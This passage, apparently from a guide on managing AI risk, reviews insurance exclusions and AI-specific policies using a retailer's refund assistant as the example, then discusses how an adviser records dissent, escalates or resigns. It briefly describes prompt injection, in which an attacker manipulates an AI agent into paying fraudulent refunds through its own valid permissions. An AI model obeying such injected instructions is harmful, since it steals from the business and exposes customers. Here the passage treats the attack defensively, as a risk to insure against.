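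In 2025, the American insurer Berkley introduced one of the broadest AI exclusions, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. Courts usually interpret ambiguous policy wording against the insurer, so they may not always enforce very broad definitions.

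In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for general liability policies. Two of them apply to a company's general operations. The narrower of these, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", and the refund assistant fits this definition. Another of the three exclusions also removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

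By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers file exclusions with state regulators so they can use them, and few of these had reached customers' policies by then.

These exclusions matter less for the refund assistant than their number suggests, because a stolen refund is neither an injury nor damaged property. The retailer should look first at its cyber policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’* calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks, and Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) notes that exclusions for attacks by AI agents are not yet widespread in such policies. But cyber policies typically cover events such as unauthorised access to a company's systems. In a prompt injection, the assistant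 may use its own valid permissions to pay the fraudster, so an insurer could argue that there was no unauthorised access.

Some newer policies explicitly cover AI losses. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* lists Armilla, in partnership with Lloyd's of London, and Munich Re among the early sellers. Munich Re covers AI model errors for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. HSB insures small and midsize businesses against lawsuits over their use of AI, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. In April 2026, Cowbell (2026) launched a US cyber policy for larger companies that expressly covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million.

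A second Cowbell policy, available to US businesses from 1 January 2027, comes closest to the retailer's problem. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) gives the example of an attacker manipulating an AI agent into making fraudulent payments. The policy may cover "unrecovered funds lost through manipulation" and the cost of investigating an incident. Unauthorised exposure of data also counts as an incident. But the third-party claims the article lists concern discrimination, intellectual property, injury and property damage, so a buyer worried about leaked addresses should check the wording on privacy claims.

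A policy's definitions can remove much of the cover it appears to offer. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model, so a routine update could end the cover. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and an insurer could argue that this exclusion applies to any language model.

Applying for insurance can also produce evidence about an assistant's safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the AIUC-1 standard, bases its prices partly on how safe an agent is, according to Fortune (2025). A high price may therefore indicate a safety problem with the assistant, but it may also mean the insurer has too little data.

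For refund fraud, the retailer might gain nothing from a policy. If the policy had a £10,000 excess, the retailer would pay the first £10,000 of each claim. A successful campaign against the assistant costs £10,000, so the insurer would pay nothing, and the retailer would bear the full £50,000 in the worst year. Insurance makes more sense for a large leak, where investigators, lawyers and claims could cost far more. The retailer would still bear any loss above the policy's limit and the loss of customers who leave. Fenwick suggests that companies fill gaps in their cover with a captive, which is an insurer they own, but the company's group would still bear the loss.

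### When the risk owner rejects the advice

A risk owner with authority may understand the advice and still disagree. Suppose the adviser wants an independent test before launch, but the head of customer service decides that the £50,000 limit makes it unnecessary. The adviser should record the dissent in a sentence or two and then help run the assistant as safely as possible. Whoever reviews the acceptance can then see that another choice was available. But if the adviser dissented on every launch, people would soon give the objections little weight, just as they would if every risk were rated "high".

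An adviser is right to *escalate* the matter, or take it to someone more senior, when outsiders face serious harm or the acceptance is invalid, for instance because the person who accepted the risk lacked authority or hid an important fact from the board. It is wrong to escalate merely because the adviser lost an argument. The adviser should normally tell the manager first, because a manager who feels ambushed may stop asking for advice. If the board ignores a danger to customers, UK law may protect an employee who reports it to the data protection regulator. Independent consultants often lack that protection and should get legal advice before reporting anything outside the company.

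Whether an adviser who disagrees with the decision should sign depends on what the signature means. If it only confirms that they gave advice, they can sign and attach their dissent, because a missing signature might suggest that no advice was given. An adviser should always refuse to sign a false statement, such as a claim that independent testers approved the detector when they did not.

Refusing to sign may not stop the project. In January 1986 Allan McDonald, a manager at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger in freezing weather. His superior signed instead, and all seven astronauts died. But McDonald had not endorsed a judgement he thought was wrong, and he later told the presidential commission about the engineers' objections.

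*Leaving* ends the adviser's part in a practice they consider wrong, and a resignation may make the board pay attention. But it also removes someone who understands the danger, and the replacement may be easier to pressure. Many people can't afford to resign, which is a good reason for companies to let advisers report directly to the board. The retailer's adviser should not leave over a disagreement about £50,000 in refunds, but should be prepared to leave if the company insists on hiding a leak from the customers it affects.
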